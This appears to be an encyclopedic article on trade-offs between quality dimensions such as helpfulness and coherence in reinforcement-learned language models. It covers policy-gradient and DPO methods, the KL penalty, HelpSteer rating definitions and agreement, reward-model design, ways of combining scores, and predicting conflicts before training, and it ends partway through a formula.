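# Trade-offs between quality dimensions such as helpfulness and coherence in reinforcement-learned language models

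## Background: reinforcement learning from scores, and what a trade-off is

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores. The model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is usually a single number, although an answer can be good in one respect and poor in another. For example, it can be helpful but hard to follow, or clear but wrong. Researchers who train models this way sometimes find that one quality improves while another gets worse. They then have to work out whether the first could have improved without the second getting worse.

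Suppose a user asks why their sourdough bread keeps collapsing. Answer A covers every likely cause but jumps back and forth between them. Answer B explains two causes in a sensible order and omits the rest. A rater scores helpfulness and coherence separately from 0 to 4, much as the annotators of the HelpSteer dataset did for five dimensions. A gets 4 for helpfulness and 2 for coherence, and B gets 3 and 4. Before training, someone has to combine each pair into one number. A plain average gives A 3 and B 3.5, so B scores higher. If helpfulness has more than two thirds of the weight, A scores higher. The choice of weights therefore determines which answer is treated as better, but the training algorithm receives only the combined score, which doesn't show how the two ratings were weighted.

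### The training loop

Training starts from a model that can already follow instructions. A frozen copy of it serves as the reference model. The copy being trained is the policy, a probability distribution over answers. The probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x is written π(y|x). Scores come from a reward model (a network trained on human or model ratings) or a model judge (a language model prompted to grade answers).

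1. The policy writes one or more answers to each prompt in a batch. It samples at random, so the answers differ.
2. The reward model or judge scores each answer.
3. The algorithm subtracts a baseline, roughly the score it would expect for that prompt. The difference is the answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. The next round samples from the changed policy.

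The simplest rule for the last step is REINFORCE. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, write it for language models with the whole answer as one action:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here θ is the policy's parameters, R the reward and b the baseline. The term on the right is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely, and the advantage R − b sets how far to move and whether to move along that direction or against it. Subtracting b makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that the average stays the same because probabilities always sum to one, so the right-hand term averages to zero, as does any constant multiple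 of it.

With a baseline of 3.25, answer A has an advantage of −0.25 and B has one of +0.25. The same +0.25 applies to every token (a word or piece of a word) in B, so training reinforces B's clear ordering as much as its decision to stop after two causes. He and colleagues prove that one score per answer still gives an unbiased gradient, provided the score is a sum of unknown rewards for the individual tokens. Over many samples, training can therefore credit the right tokens, but it cannot recover the separate dimensions once they have been added together.

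Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) refines this in two ways. It takes several update steps on each batch, and for each token it tracks the ratio ρ between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy sampled it. PPO then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where A is the advantage. If ε is 0.2, a token with a positive advantage gets no further push once it has become 20% more likely. Clipping thus removes the incentive to move the ratio outside the interval, in the words of the original paper, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO also learns its baseline: a second network, the value function, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. Language models may not need all of this machinery. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average,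 and that a plain policy gradient beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate across their datasets and models.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For a group of only A and B, the advantages are −1 and +1. Scores of 1 and 4 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the gap. As Lambert (2026) discusses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prompts whose answers score almost alike therefore get larger advantages than they would without this division. If all the answers tie, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes for problems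 that all or none of the samples solve. The tied answers may still differ a great deal in some quality that the reward leaves out.

### The KL penalty and its ideal solution

Nothing in the loop so far keeps the policy near the model it started from. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

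The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the reference model rarely gives. PPO's clipping instead limits each update relative to the policy that wrote the batch, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference model.

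This objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives step by step. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β. Adding and subtracting the logarithm of a normalising constant Z(x) turns that average into the KL divergence between π and one fixed distribution, minus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore

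$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by an exponential of its reward, and β sets how steep the exponential is.

To see what β does, add an answer C to the sourdough example, complete and well ordered, with a 4 on both dimensions. Suppose the reference model writes C once in a thousand times and otherwise writes A and B equally often. The reward is the plain average of the two scores, so A earns 3, B 3.5 and C 4. These figures are invented, but the rest is arithmetic:

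| Policy | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Mean helpfulness | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 49.95% | 49.95% | 0.1% | 3.50 | 3.00 |
| β = 1 | 37.7% | 62.1% | 0.2% | 3.38 | 3.25 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 76.7% | 22.8% | 3.23 | 3.99 |
| β = 0.05 | under 0.1% | 2.2% | 97.8% | 3.98 | 4.00 |

A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β moves probability to the top-scoring answers, even if the reference model rarely gave them. As β decreases, helpfulness first drops because B displaces A, and recovers only when C displaces B. A researcher who trained only at β = 1 and β = 0.1 would report that raising coherence had lowered helpfulness, although the model could write an answer with full marks on both.

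Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give the general rule behind the table. Under the ideal solution, the change in any second score s is a covariance that one can estimate from the reference model's own answers:

$$\Delta s = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(s,\ \frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

Helpfulness falls at β = 1 because, among the answers that the reference model usually writes, the more helpful one has the lower total reward. As β shrinks, the best answers increasingly dominate the covariance. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows that, in this limit, the loss on a second objective vanishes only if both objectives have the same best answers. Here, C is the best answer for both. Without C, the policy would settle on B, and mean helpfulness would fall to 3.

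A small β weakens the penalty, which Ahmadian and colleagues call crucial because optimising a reward model without it makes the output less coherent. However, Lambert reports that many recent training runs for reasoning, where a program can check the answer, omit the penalty.

Real training runs also fall short of the formula. A run that samples eight answers per prompt would sample C in about one group in 125, and an answer that is never sampled cannot receive a positive advantage. Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured the shortfall on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model and a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter one. They estimated the highest possible reward at each KL divergence and compared trained policies with that limit. PPO and GRPO were well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. Best-of-N sampling, which draws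 N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit but needed almost 10,000 draws per prompt at the largest divergences. The scores from one training run can therefore be well below what the reward and the reference model allow.

### Direct preference optimisation

Some of the evidence on trade-offs comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which is not a policy-gradient method. DPO works from a fixed set of answer pairs in which a rater preferred one answer, y_w, to the other, y_l. It assumes that the chance of this preference is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ is the logistic function. Solving the ideal solution above for the reward gives r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z, and since Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, it cancels in the difference. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

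$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

DPO and the policy-gradient methods therefore aim at the same kind of solution in different ways. Standard DPO samples no new answers during training, so it gets no feedback on the answers the policy has begun to write. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes how training can lower the probability of both, with the rejected answer falling faster, and possibly raise the probability of answers that appear nowhere in the data. A decline in quality after DPO may come from this side effect, so it is indirect evidence about what a policy gradient would do with the same preferences.

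### When a decline is a trade-off

One result dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of attainable results that no other attainable result dominates. In the example, C dominates both A and B. Without C, A and B would both lie on the frontier, since each beats the other on some dimension. On the frontier, a gain on one dimension requires a loss on another, while below it both can improve. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) uses "conflict" to mean the unavoidable trade-offs near the frontier. "Attainable" must be defined for a particular model, training method and budget, because a larger model might routinely write C while a smaller one never does.

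Researchers also plot a frontier of reward against KL divergence by training at several values of β, as *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) does for a 7-billion-parameter model. The curve shows how much reward the model gains for a given amount of drift. It cannot show whether a gain in helpfulness came from a loss of coherence, because the reward combines the two into one score.

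A drop in one dimension is a trade-off in the strict sense if no attainable policy could avoid it while keeping the gain in the other. Helpfulness and concision plausibly trade off in this way. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained Llama-2-7B towards both, using an extension of DPO with an adjustable weight. Low weights on helpfulness favoured concision, and high weights favoured helpfulness. In their main setting, no weight improved both over the starting model. This is good evidence of a trade-off for that model and method, but it comes from one run per weight, and the method may have missed a better policy.

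Other losses are avoidable, and some may come from the reward itself. If the sourdough reward counted helpfulness alone, A and C would tie at 4. The exponential would multiply both by the same factor, so A would stay about 500 times as common as C however small β became. Mean coherence would fall from 3 towards 2, although C is as helpful as A and more coherent. Even a small weight on coherence would break the tie. Training can cause a similar loss with a sound reward if it never samples C or stops too early. Over-optimisation is another avoidable loss, in which the proxy score that training maximises keeps rising while a more trusted reference score stalls or falls. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the resulting loss of true reward grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β, so a flawed reward does more harm when the penalty is weak.

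A decline can also be an artefact of measurement. Tsoi and Dönmez trained another model, Alpaca-7B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset with scores from GPT-4. Every trained version scored below its starting model on the second dimension, whether that was honesty, instruction-following or truthfulness. This looked like a conflict with helpfulness, but the answers had also become long and repetitive, running to about 970 words in the worst case. When the researchers generated new answers from the same trained models with a setting that discourages repetition, average length fell by 59% and the scores on both dimensions rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For comparison, helpfulness rose by about 0.08 in one of their successful HelpSteer runs. The same reward model scored both sets of answers, and the wording had changed along with the length, so the experiment cannot separate a real improvement in the text from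 the scorer's possible bias against repetition. Still, because the models' parameters were identical in both conditions, at least part of the apparent conflict came from how the researchers generated the answers.

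## Defining the quality dimensions and scoring them

Whether a study finds that coherence fell while helpfulness rose depends on what its raters counted as each. One widely used set of definitions comes from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023). About 200 annotators in the United States rated the dataset's 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions. They rated each answer without comparing it with other answers to the same prompt.

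| Dimension | What the annotators judged | Score of 0 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Overall usefulness | Misses what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Accuracy, and coverage of everything the prompt asked for | Entirely wrong or irrelevant | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Clarity, self-consistency and lack of repetition | Incomprehensible | Clear and consistent throughout |
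| Complexity | Vocabulary and level of expertise | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | Length and detail, relative to what the user would expect | As short as possible | Long, wordy or very detailed |

The definitions overlap. Helpfulness is a rating of the whole answer, so it depends partly on the other dimensions, which together account for 73% of its variance in HelpSteer. Repetition lowers coherence and tends to raise verbosity, so a model that starts to repeat itself would seem to show a conflict between coherence and length, even if it could have written longer answers that were perfectly clear.

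Complexity and verbosity describe an answer rather than grade it, so a higher score on either is an improvement only if users want it. Expert vocabulary suits a specialist but may confuse a beginner, and the right length depends on the request. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in the guidelines for the follow-up dataset, in which the prompt asks a yes-or-no question about whether a paragraph contains any religious comments. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness and 0 for verbosity, while a full sentence with the same content gets 3 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity. In another example, a list of twenty eczema remedies gets the top score for verbosity but only 3 for helpfulness.

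### How far raters agree

HelpSteer had one annotator per answer, so it offers no measure of agreement. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues engaged about 1,000 annotators and had at least three of them rate each answer. They measured agreement with a quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\text{observed mean squared gap between two raters}}{\text{mean squared gap expected by chance}}$$

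Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree no more than randomly paired ratings would.

| Dimension | Mean, HelpSteer | Mean, HelpSteer2 | Kappa, HelpSteer2 | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 0.79 | – | – |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
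| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Coherence could have a low kappa even if raters were no further apart on it than on helpfulness, because most answers scored near 4 for coherence. Even randomly paired ratings would therefore be close together, and small gaps are enough to lower kappa. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.65 for coherence and 1.27 for helpfulness. A rough calculation from these figures puts the typical gap between two raters below one point on both dimensions, and no larger on coherence. However, the answers differed less in coherence, so a single coherence rating is weaker evidence of which answer is better.

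Agreement among unselected raters would be lower than in the table. Kappa for coherence rose from 0.17 to 0.39 after the researchers clarified edge cases (such as whether coherence depends on earlier turns of a conversation), removed unreliable annotators and kept only the three ratings closest to each other. It rose to 0.43 after they dropped answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. In all, they excluded about half of the annotations.

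Correctness and helpfulness correlate so strongly in HelpSteer2 that they share about 89% of their variance. This may be because wrong answers are of little use, or because annotators' overall impression of an answer influences both scores. Either way, few answers in the dataset score much higher on one dimension than on the other, so a model trained on it has few examples from which to learn the difference.

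### Several measurements called coherence

Even HelpSteer used two definitions of coherence. The annotators followed the one in the table, but Wang and colleagues evaluated their trained models by perplexity under Llama 2 13B, a base model that has learned only to predict text. For an answer of T tokens, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{<t})\right).$$

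HelpSteer took low perplexity as a sign of coherence. Perplexity is low when each token is easy to predict from the ones before. There is some support for this measure, since Llama 2 13B could tell original texts from copies with shuffled sentences 99.7% of the time for legal documents and 98.5% for Reddit posts. But repetition also makes text easy to predict, and HelpSteer's guidelines count repetition against coherence.

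One of their experiments gives a further reason to doubt that perplexity measures what the annotators meant by coherence. They trained a model to write answers with specified scores on each dimension, then repeated the training with one dimension's labels left out. Perplexity was 2.88 with all the labels and 2.97 without the coherence labels. It rose more when they left out the labels for helpfulness (3.07) or verbosity (3.72). If perplexity measured coherence as the annotators understood it, leaving out the coherence labels should have raised it the most.

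Model judges follow written definitions, which also differ. Many come from research on activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations as it writes, and sometimes garbles the text. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026), the judge scores fluency alone, from 0 to 2, and ignores whether the answer is on topic. The judge in *Model vs. User* (2026) scores grammar and internal consistency from 1 to 100, but gives a completely off-topic answer less than 25. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) defines a score of 100 as a clear train of thought "in relation to the question", whether or not the facts are right. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reproduces a prompt in which 100 means the model clearly understood the question and the answer has no hallucinations. In *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026), the lowest of five levels includes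 answers that don't respond to the prompt in good faith.

Suppose a user asks why their sourdough keeps collapsing and receives a well-written paragraph about descaling a kettle. The scores below follow from the wording of each definition, not from a judge's ratings.

| Definition of coherence or fluency | Likely score for the kettle answer |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer's guidelines (0–4) | 4 |
| Perplexity of the answer text | Low, so coherent |
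| *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (0–2) | 2 |
| *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (0–100) | Below 100, but the wording doesn't settle how far |
| *Steer Like the LLM* (0–100) | Well below 100 |
| *Model vs. User* (1–100) | 1–24 |
| *Mind the Performance Gap* (1–5) | 1 |

In a similar example from HelpSteer's guidelines, the prompt asks for a two-sentence summary of a paragraph, and the answer copies the paragraph's opening sentence. The answer scores 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence.

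A model that drifted off topic but still wrote fluently would count as coherent under some definitions but not others. If coherence includes responsiveness to the question, it overlaps with helpfulness, so the two scores tend to move together and a trade-off between them is harder to see. If coherence also requires the absence of hallucinations, a loss of accuracy can look like a loss of coherence. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) guards against this by including an instruction that a completely incorrect answer could still score 100 for coherence.

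The choice can also affect which models researchers test. In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) search for the strongest steering at which a judge still rates the text as coherent. If the judge ignored relevance, the same search could accept settings that push the answers off topic.

### Predicting five scores with one network

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that predicts a score for every HelpSteer dimension at once. It starts from a language model, which turns a text into a vector called the hidden state. The language model's last layer normally converts this vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Nemotron-4-340B, the hidden state has 18,432 numbers and the vocabulary has 256,000 tokens.

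To build the reward model, NVIDIA replaced that layer with one that has five outputs, often called heads. Each head k has its own list of weights, w_k, and multiplies it with the hidden state h at the end of the answer:

$$s_k = w_k\cdot h,\qquad k=1,\dots,5$$

Training reduces the mean squared difference between these five numbers and the human ratings. All the heads take the same hidden state as input, so their outputs may not measure separate qualities. Since the human ratings for helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide, those two heads can both predict well using much the same features.

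A weighted sum then turns the five scores into one reward. Wang and colleagues searched for the weights that worked best on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two answers a higher score. For the 340-billion-parameter model, they chose 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.74 for correctness, 0.46 for coherence, 0.47 for complexity and −0.33 for verbosity. With these weights, the human ratings in the yes-or-no example give "No" a reward of 6.00 and the full sentence 5.51. Without the verbosity penalty, the full sentence would score higher, at 6.17, because its complexity rating is one point higher.

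Predicting all five dimensions may slightly reduce accuracy. In the later *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a 70-billion-parameter model scored 93.0% on RewardBench when trained on helpfulness alone and 92.4% when trained on all five dimensions. Predicting only helpfulness also removes the need to choose weights for combining the scores. But a researcher who wants to know whether coherence fell as helpfulness rose needs both scores.

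### Choosing a scoring format

A rater can also say which of two answers is better instead of giving each an absolute score. Wang and colleagues compared the two formats directly by having annotators score both answers, then choose the better one and say how much better it was, with no option for a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference, so comparison picks up differences that a five-point scale misses. The formats were about equally good for training reward models. The best model trained only on scores reached 93.0% on RewardBench, and the best trained only on preferences reached 92.7%.

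Absolute scores make it easier to track a dimension through training. A 3 for coherence is meant to mean the same thing for every prompt and every version of the model. A reward model trained on preferences learns only how answers to the same prompt compare, because adding a constant to all their rewards doesn't change its training loss. One such model gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, so a reward of −5 means little without the rewards of other answers to the same prompt.

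Comparisons can also depend on the order of the answers. The annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. The second answer also more often received the higher helpfulness score, so it may really have been better. Model judges can be far more sensitive to order, so researchers often randomise it.

Absolute scores and pairwise comparisons can be used to check each other. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, had a judge score steered answers from 0 to 100, then compare pairs of answers in a tournament. The tournament confirmed the ranking of steering strengths, so the ranking was not a product of the 0–100 scale, although it could still reflect the judge's bias.

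A judge can score every dimension in one call or score each in a separate call. A single call is cheaper and lets the judge decide which dimension a flaw belongs to. With separate calls, the judge scores coherence without seeing its helpfulness score. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* uses separate calls and instructs the judge to ignore accuracy, helpfulness and politeness, among other things. The judge still reads the whole answer, so its overall impression may affect the score.

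Human raters are the natural standard for whether people find an answer clear or useful, but they are expensive and can't assess every kind of answer. HelpSteer2 needed an average of 3.4 annotators per answer and filtered out prompts with code because the annotators lacked the expertise. A model judge can score every answer at every stage of training, but its scores may not match people's preferences.

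Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with a rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on difficult RewardBench questions. The rival led by at most 2.2 percentage points where people had decided which answer was better, but by 10.8 to 19.2 points where GPT-4 had decided. They suggest that the rival had learned GPT-4's preferences, since its training data seems to have included GPT-4 judgements. A researcher with only the GPT-4 labels would have found a much larger difference in quality than one with only the human labels.

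### How a combined verdict can hide a loss

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant of GRPO that uses only the order of the rewards within a group. GPT-5 compared answers from the variant and GRPO, picking a winner on each of HelpSteer's five dimensions. The answer that won the most dimensions won the comparison. At its best, the variant won about 60% of comparisons.

Choi and colleagues report only this overall rate, not a rate for each dimension, so the result cannot show whether coherence improved. Under their rule, a model could lose on correctness and coherence for every prompt and still win every comparison. A narrow win on one dimension also counts as much as a severe loss on another. The judge has to name a winner on complexity without being told whether more complexity is better, whereas for verbosity it looks for an appropriate length.

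An average takes the size of each change into account, but gains can cancel losses. Suppose that higher is better on all five dimensions and that training changes helpfulness by +0.6, correctness by −0.1, coherence by −0.8, and complexity and appropriate length by +0.2 each:

| Way of combining the changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Improvement, by 3 to 2 |
| Average | +0.02 |
| Geometric gain | −0.29 |
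| Lowest single change | −0.80 |

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, introduced geometric gain for steering several traits at once. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, its size is the geometric mean of the absolute changes:

$$\left(\prod_{k=1}^{K}|\Delta_k|\right)^{1/K}$$

The sign is positive only if every dimension improves. This reveals the loss in the example, but a random drop of 0.01 in one dimension would also make the result negative. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* uses a more lenient rule, the harmonic mean of three scores from 0 to 2. The total is zero if any score is zero, but scores of 2, 2 and 1 still give 1.5. The simplest safeguard is to report every dimension separately, so that readers can see the fall of 0.8 in coherence.

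### Ceiling effects

Coherence averaged 3.64 out of 4 in HelpSteer2, and Wang and colleagues concluded that coherent writing is no longer a challenge for stronger models. If a model starts at this level, training can raise its mean coherence score by at most 0.36 but could lower it by ten times as much. Helpfulness averaged 2.87, so it could rise by up to 1.13. Even if training affected both qualities equally, only helpfulness could show a large gain.

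The ceiling can also turn a mixed result into an apparent decline. For example, a reference model might produce 100 answers, 80 with a coherence score of 4 and 20 with a 2, for a mean of 3.6. Training then makes 40 of the top-scoring answers clearer and the other 40 slightly less clear. The clearer answers stay at 4, because the scale has no higher score, while the less clear ones drop to 3. The mean falls to 3.2, although as many answers improved as got worse. A pairwise comparison with the reference model's answers would show 40 wins, 40 losses and 20 ties.

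Ties at the maximum score also weaken the training signal. When all the sampled answers get the same coherence score, that score has no effect on their advantages, so coherence affects training only once the policy produces some answers that score lower.

A finer scale does not necessarily give scores more room to rise. In *Model vs. User*, even a short, well-formed response qualifies for the band from 85 to 100. Harder prompts, such as requests for long explanations, are more likely to separate good answers from very good ones. Some researchers instead try to preserve coherence rather than raise it. Herbster and colleagues looked for the settings that most improved the target trait while keeping coherence at 90% or more of its baseline. This suits a dimension that can hardly rise, but a 10% loss can matter. On HelpSteer's scale, it would lower the mean from 3.64 to 3.28, slightly below the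 average for the weaker model that wrote the original HelpSteer answers.

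## Predicting before training which dimensions will conflict

Researchers would like to know before training whether raising helpfulness is likely to lower coherence, because scoring a few hundred answers takes much less work than training a model. Tsoi and Dönmez looked for warning signs in the preference data and in the reference model's own answers. They paired helpfulness with four other dimensions from HelpSteer and three from UltraFeedback, then trained models on each pair to see whether the signs predicted which dimensions would conflict.

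### Conflict rate and score correlation

Tsoi and Dönmez took pairs of answers to the same prompt and dropped any pair that tied on either dimension. The conflict rate is the share of the remaining pairs in which one answer scores higher for helpfulness and the other scores higher on the second dimension. In the sourdough example, A is more helpful than B but less coherent, so this pair counts as a conflict. B and C tie for coherence, so that pair is excluded.

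Tsoi and Dönmez measured the score correlation on answers from the reference model, which they had fine-tuned on the more helpful answers in each dataset. The model wrote one answer to each of 400 prompts. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several dimensions separately, then rated every answer for helpfulness and for the second dimension, and the researchers correlated the two sets of scores.

This correlation has two weaknesses. First, ArmoRM may separate the dimensions less well than people do. Its scores for helpfulness and coherence correlated at 0.911, while the human ratings in HelpSteer, which cover different answers, correlated at 0.635. Second, with only one answer per prompt, the correlation partly reflects how hard the prompts are. If hard prompts lead to answers that are both unhelpful and incoherent, the correlation is high, even if the more helpful of two answers to the same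 prompt is usually less coherent.

For training, they used multi-objective DPO (MODPO). Each training pair contains a more helpful answer y_w and a less helpful one y_l. A separate reward model for the second dimension gives the difference m between their scores. If g is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, MODPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{g-(1-w)\,m}{w}\right),$$

where w is the weight on helpfulness. When the more helpful answer is also better on the second dimension, m is positive and training has to widen the gap between the answers further to reach the same loss. When it is worse, m is negative and a smaller gap is enough. Each value of w produces a separate model.

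| Dataset and second dimension | Conflict rate | Score correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer correctness | 0.027 | 0.981 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer coherence | 0.067 | 0.911 | 5 of 5 |
| HelpSteer complexity | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2 of 5 |
| HelpSteer verbosity, towards longer answers | 0.226 | −0.162 | 1 of 6 |
| HelpSteer verbosity, towards concision | 0.774 | 0.162 | 0 of 6 |
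| UltraFeedback honesty | 0.181 | 0.854 | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback instruction-following | 0.164 | 0.879 | 0 of 5 |
| UltraFeedback truthfulness | 0.192 | 0.810 | 0 of 5 |

Verbosity appears twice because the researchers trained once towards longer answers and once towards shorter ones. Reversing the preferred direction turns every agreement into a conflict, so the two conflict rates add up to 1.

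### Where the prediction worked

On HelpSteer, the measurements predicted the outcome of training well. Helpfulness and coherence rarely conflicted in the data, and training raised both at every weight, helpfulness from 0.621 to between 0.676 and 0.703 and coherence from 0.730 to between 0.748 and 0.770.

The weight made little difference. Helpfulness was highest at w = 0.1, where it had the least weight. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with a setting that discourages repetition, each score was almost the same at every weight and still above the reference model's, so there was no trade-off between this pair for the weight to control.

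However, a low conflict rate and a high correlation did not guarantee that both scores would improve. Another set of runs excluded training examples longer than 512 tokens, which removed about two thirds of the HelpSteer pairs. The conflict rate for coherence was 0.060 and the correlation was 0.912, nearly the same as before, yet both scores improved at only two of six weights.

Concision had by far the highest conflict rate, which fits the trade-off with helpfulness described earlier. At w = 0.1, answers averaged 41 words and scored 0.573 on helpfulness, compared with 202 words and 0.621 for the reference model. At w = 0.8, helpfulness reached 0.696, but answers averaged 217 words. At w = 0.4, answers were shorter than the reference model's and mean helpfulness was 0.007 higher. Tsoi and Dönmez do not count this as a joint improvement, presumably because the helpfulness gain was too small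 to distinguish from noise. Better evidence of a trade-off is that every increase in helpfulness between w = 0.1 and w = 0.8 came with longer answers.

The score correlation would not have predicted this trade-off, because it was slightly positive for concision. Among the reference model's answers, shorter ones tended to score a little higher for helpfulness, whereas HelpSteer's annotators usually found the longer of two answers more helpful.

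A further experiment suggests that the trade-off depends partly on how the reward model learns concision. The researchers retrained the reward model using only pairs in which the shorter answer was also the more helpful one. At w = 0.1, helpfulness rose to 0.691 while average length fell to 109 words. ArmoRM's verbosity score barely changed, so by that measure the answers were no more concise. The selected pairs also differed from the full set in number and content, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of conflict.

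### Why the prediction failed on UltraFeedback

The UltraFeedback pairs had high correlations and fairly low conflict rates, but no model improved on both dimensions. Helpfulness itself fell in 13 of the 15 runs, and most of the models became worse on both scores, so this doesn't look like a conflict between dimensions.

They had also become long-winded. The reference model averaged 234 words, while the trained models averaged between 599 and 972, and at least 88% of their answers repeated some sequence of four words. As described earlier, discouraging repetition raised the scores of the same trained models by 0.10 to 0.15. The reference model's scores changed by only about 0.01, so the comparison between the trained models and the reference model changed too. The table averages the differences over the five weights:

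| Second dimension | Change in helpfulness, ordinary decoding | Change in second dimension, ordinary decoding | Change in helpfulness, repetition control | Change in second dimension, repetition control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| Instruction-following | −0.03 | −0.09 | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Truthfulness | 0.00 | −0.14 | +0.11 | −0.03 |

With repetition control, mean honesty and instruction-following rose along with helpfulness at every weight, as the measurements had suggested. Truthfulness stayed below the reference model's score at every weight. It had the lowest correlation and the highest conflict rate of the three, so there may be a mild trade-off between it and helpfulness. But the trained models' answers were still two to three times as long as the reference model's and more repetitive, so length could also explain the remaining drop in truthfulness.

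It is unclear why repetition distorted the scores so much on UltraFeedback. Repetition control shortened the HelpSteer models' answers by 49% and removed even more of their repetition, but their scores hardly changed. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback correlate more strongly with length than HelpSteer's human ratings do, and that HelpSteer's separate verbosity score helps keep length from affecting its other scores. The base models also differed between the two datasets, which could matter. Scores from people, or from a model unrelated to ArmoRM, would help show whether the less repetitive answers were really better.

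Each result comes from a single training run with a form of DPO, so applying the predictions to policy-gradient training is an inference. Unlike MODPO, policy-gradient training scores the policy's current answers, so a reward that penalised repetition could stop the drift towards 900-word answers.

### How much each dimension should gain

A correlation can suggest whether a dimension will rise, but not by how much. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, derived a formula for the size of the gain when optimisation is gentle. Let r be the reward, J the human rating of one dimension and d the KL divergence from the reference model. The formula is

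$$\Delta J \approx A\sqrt{d}+B\,d.$$

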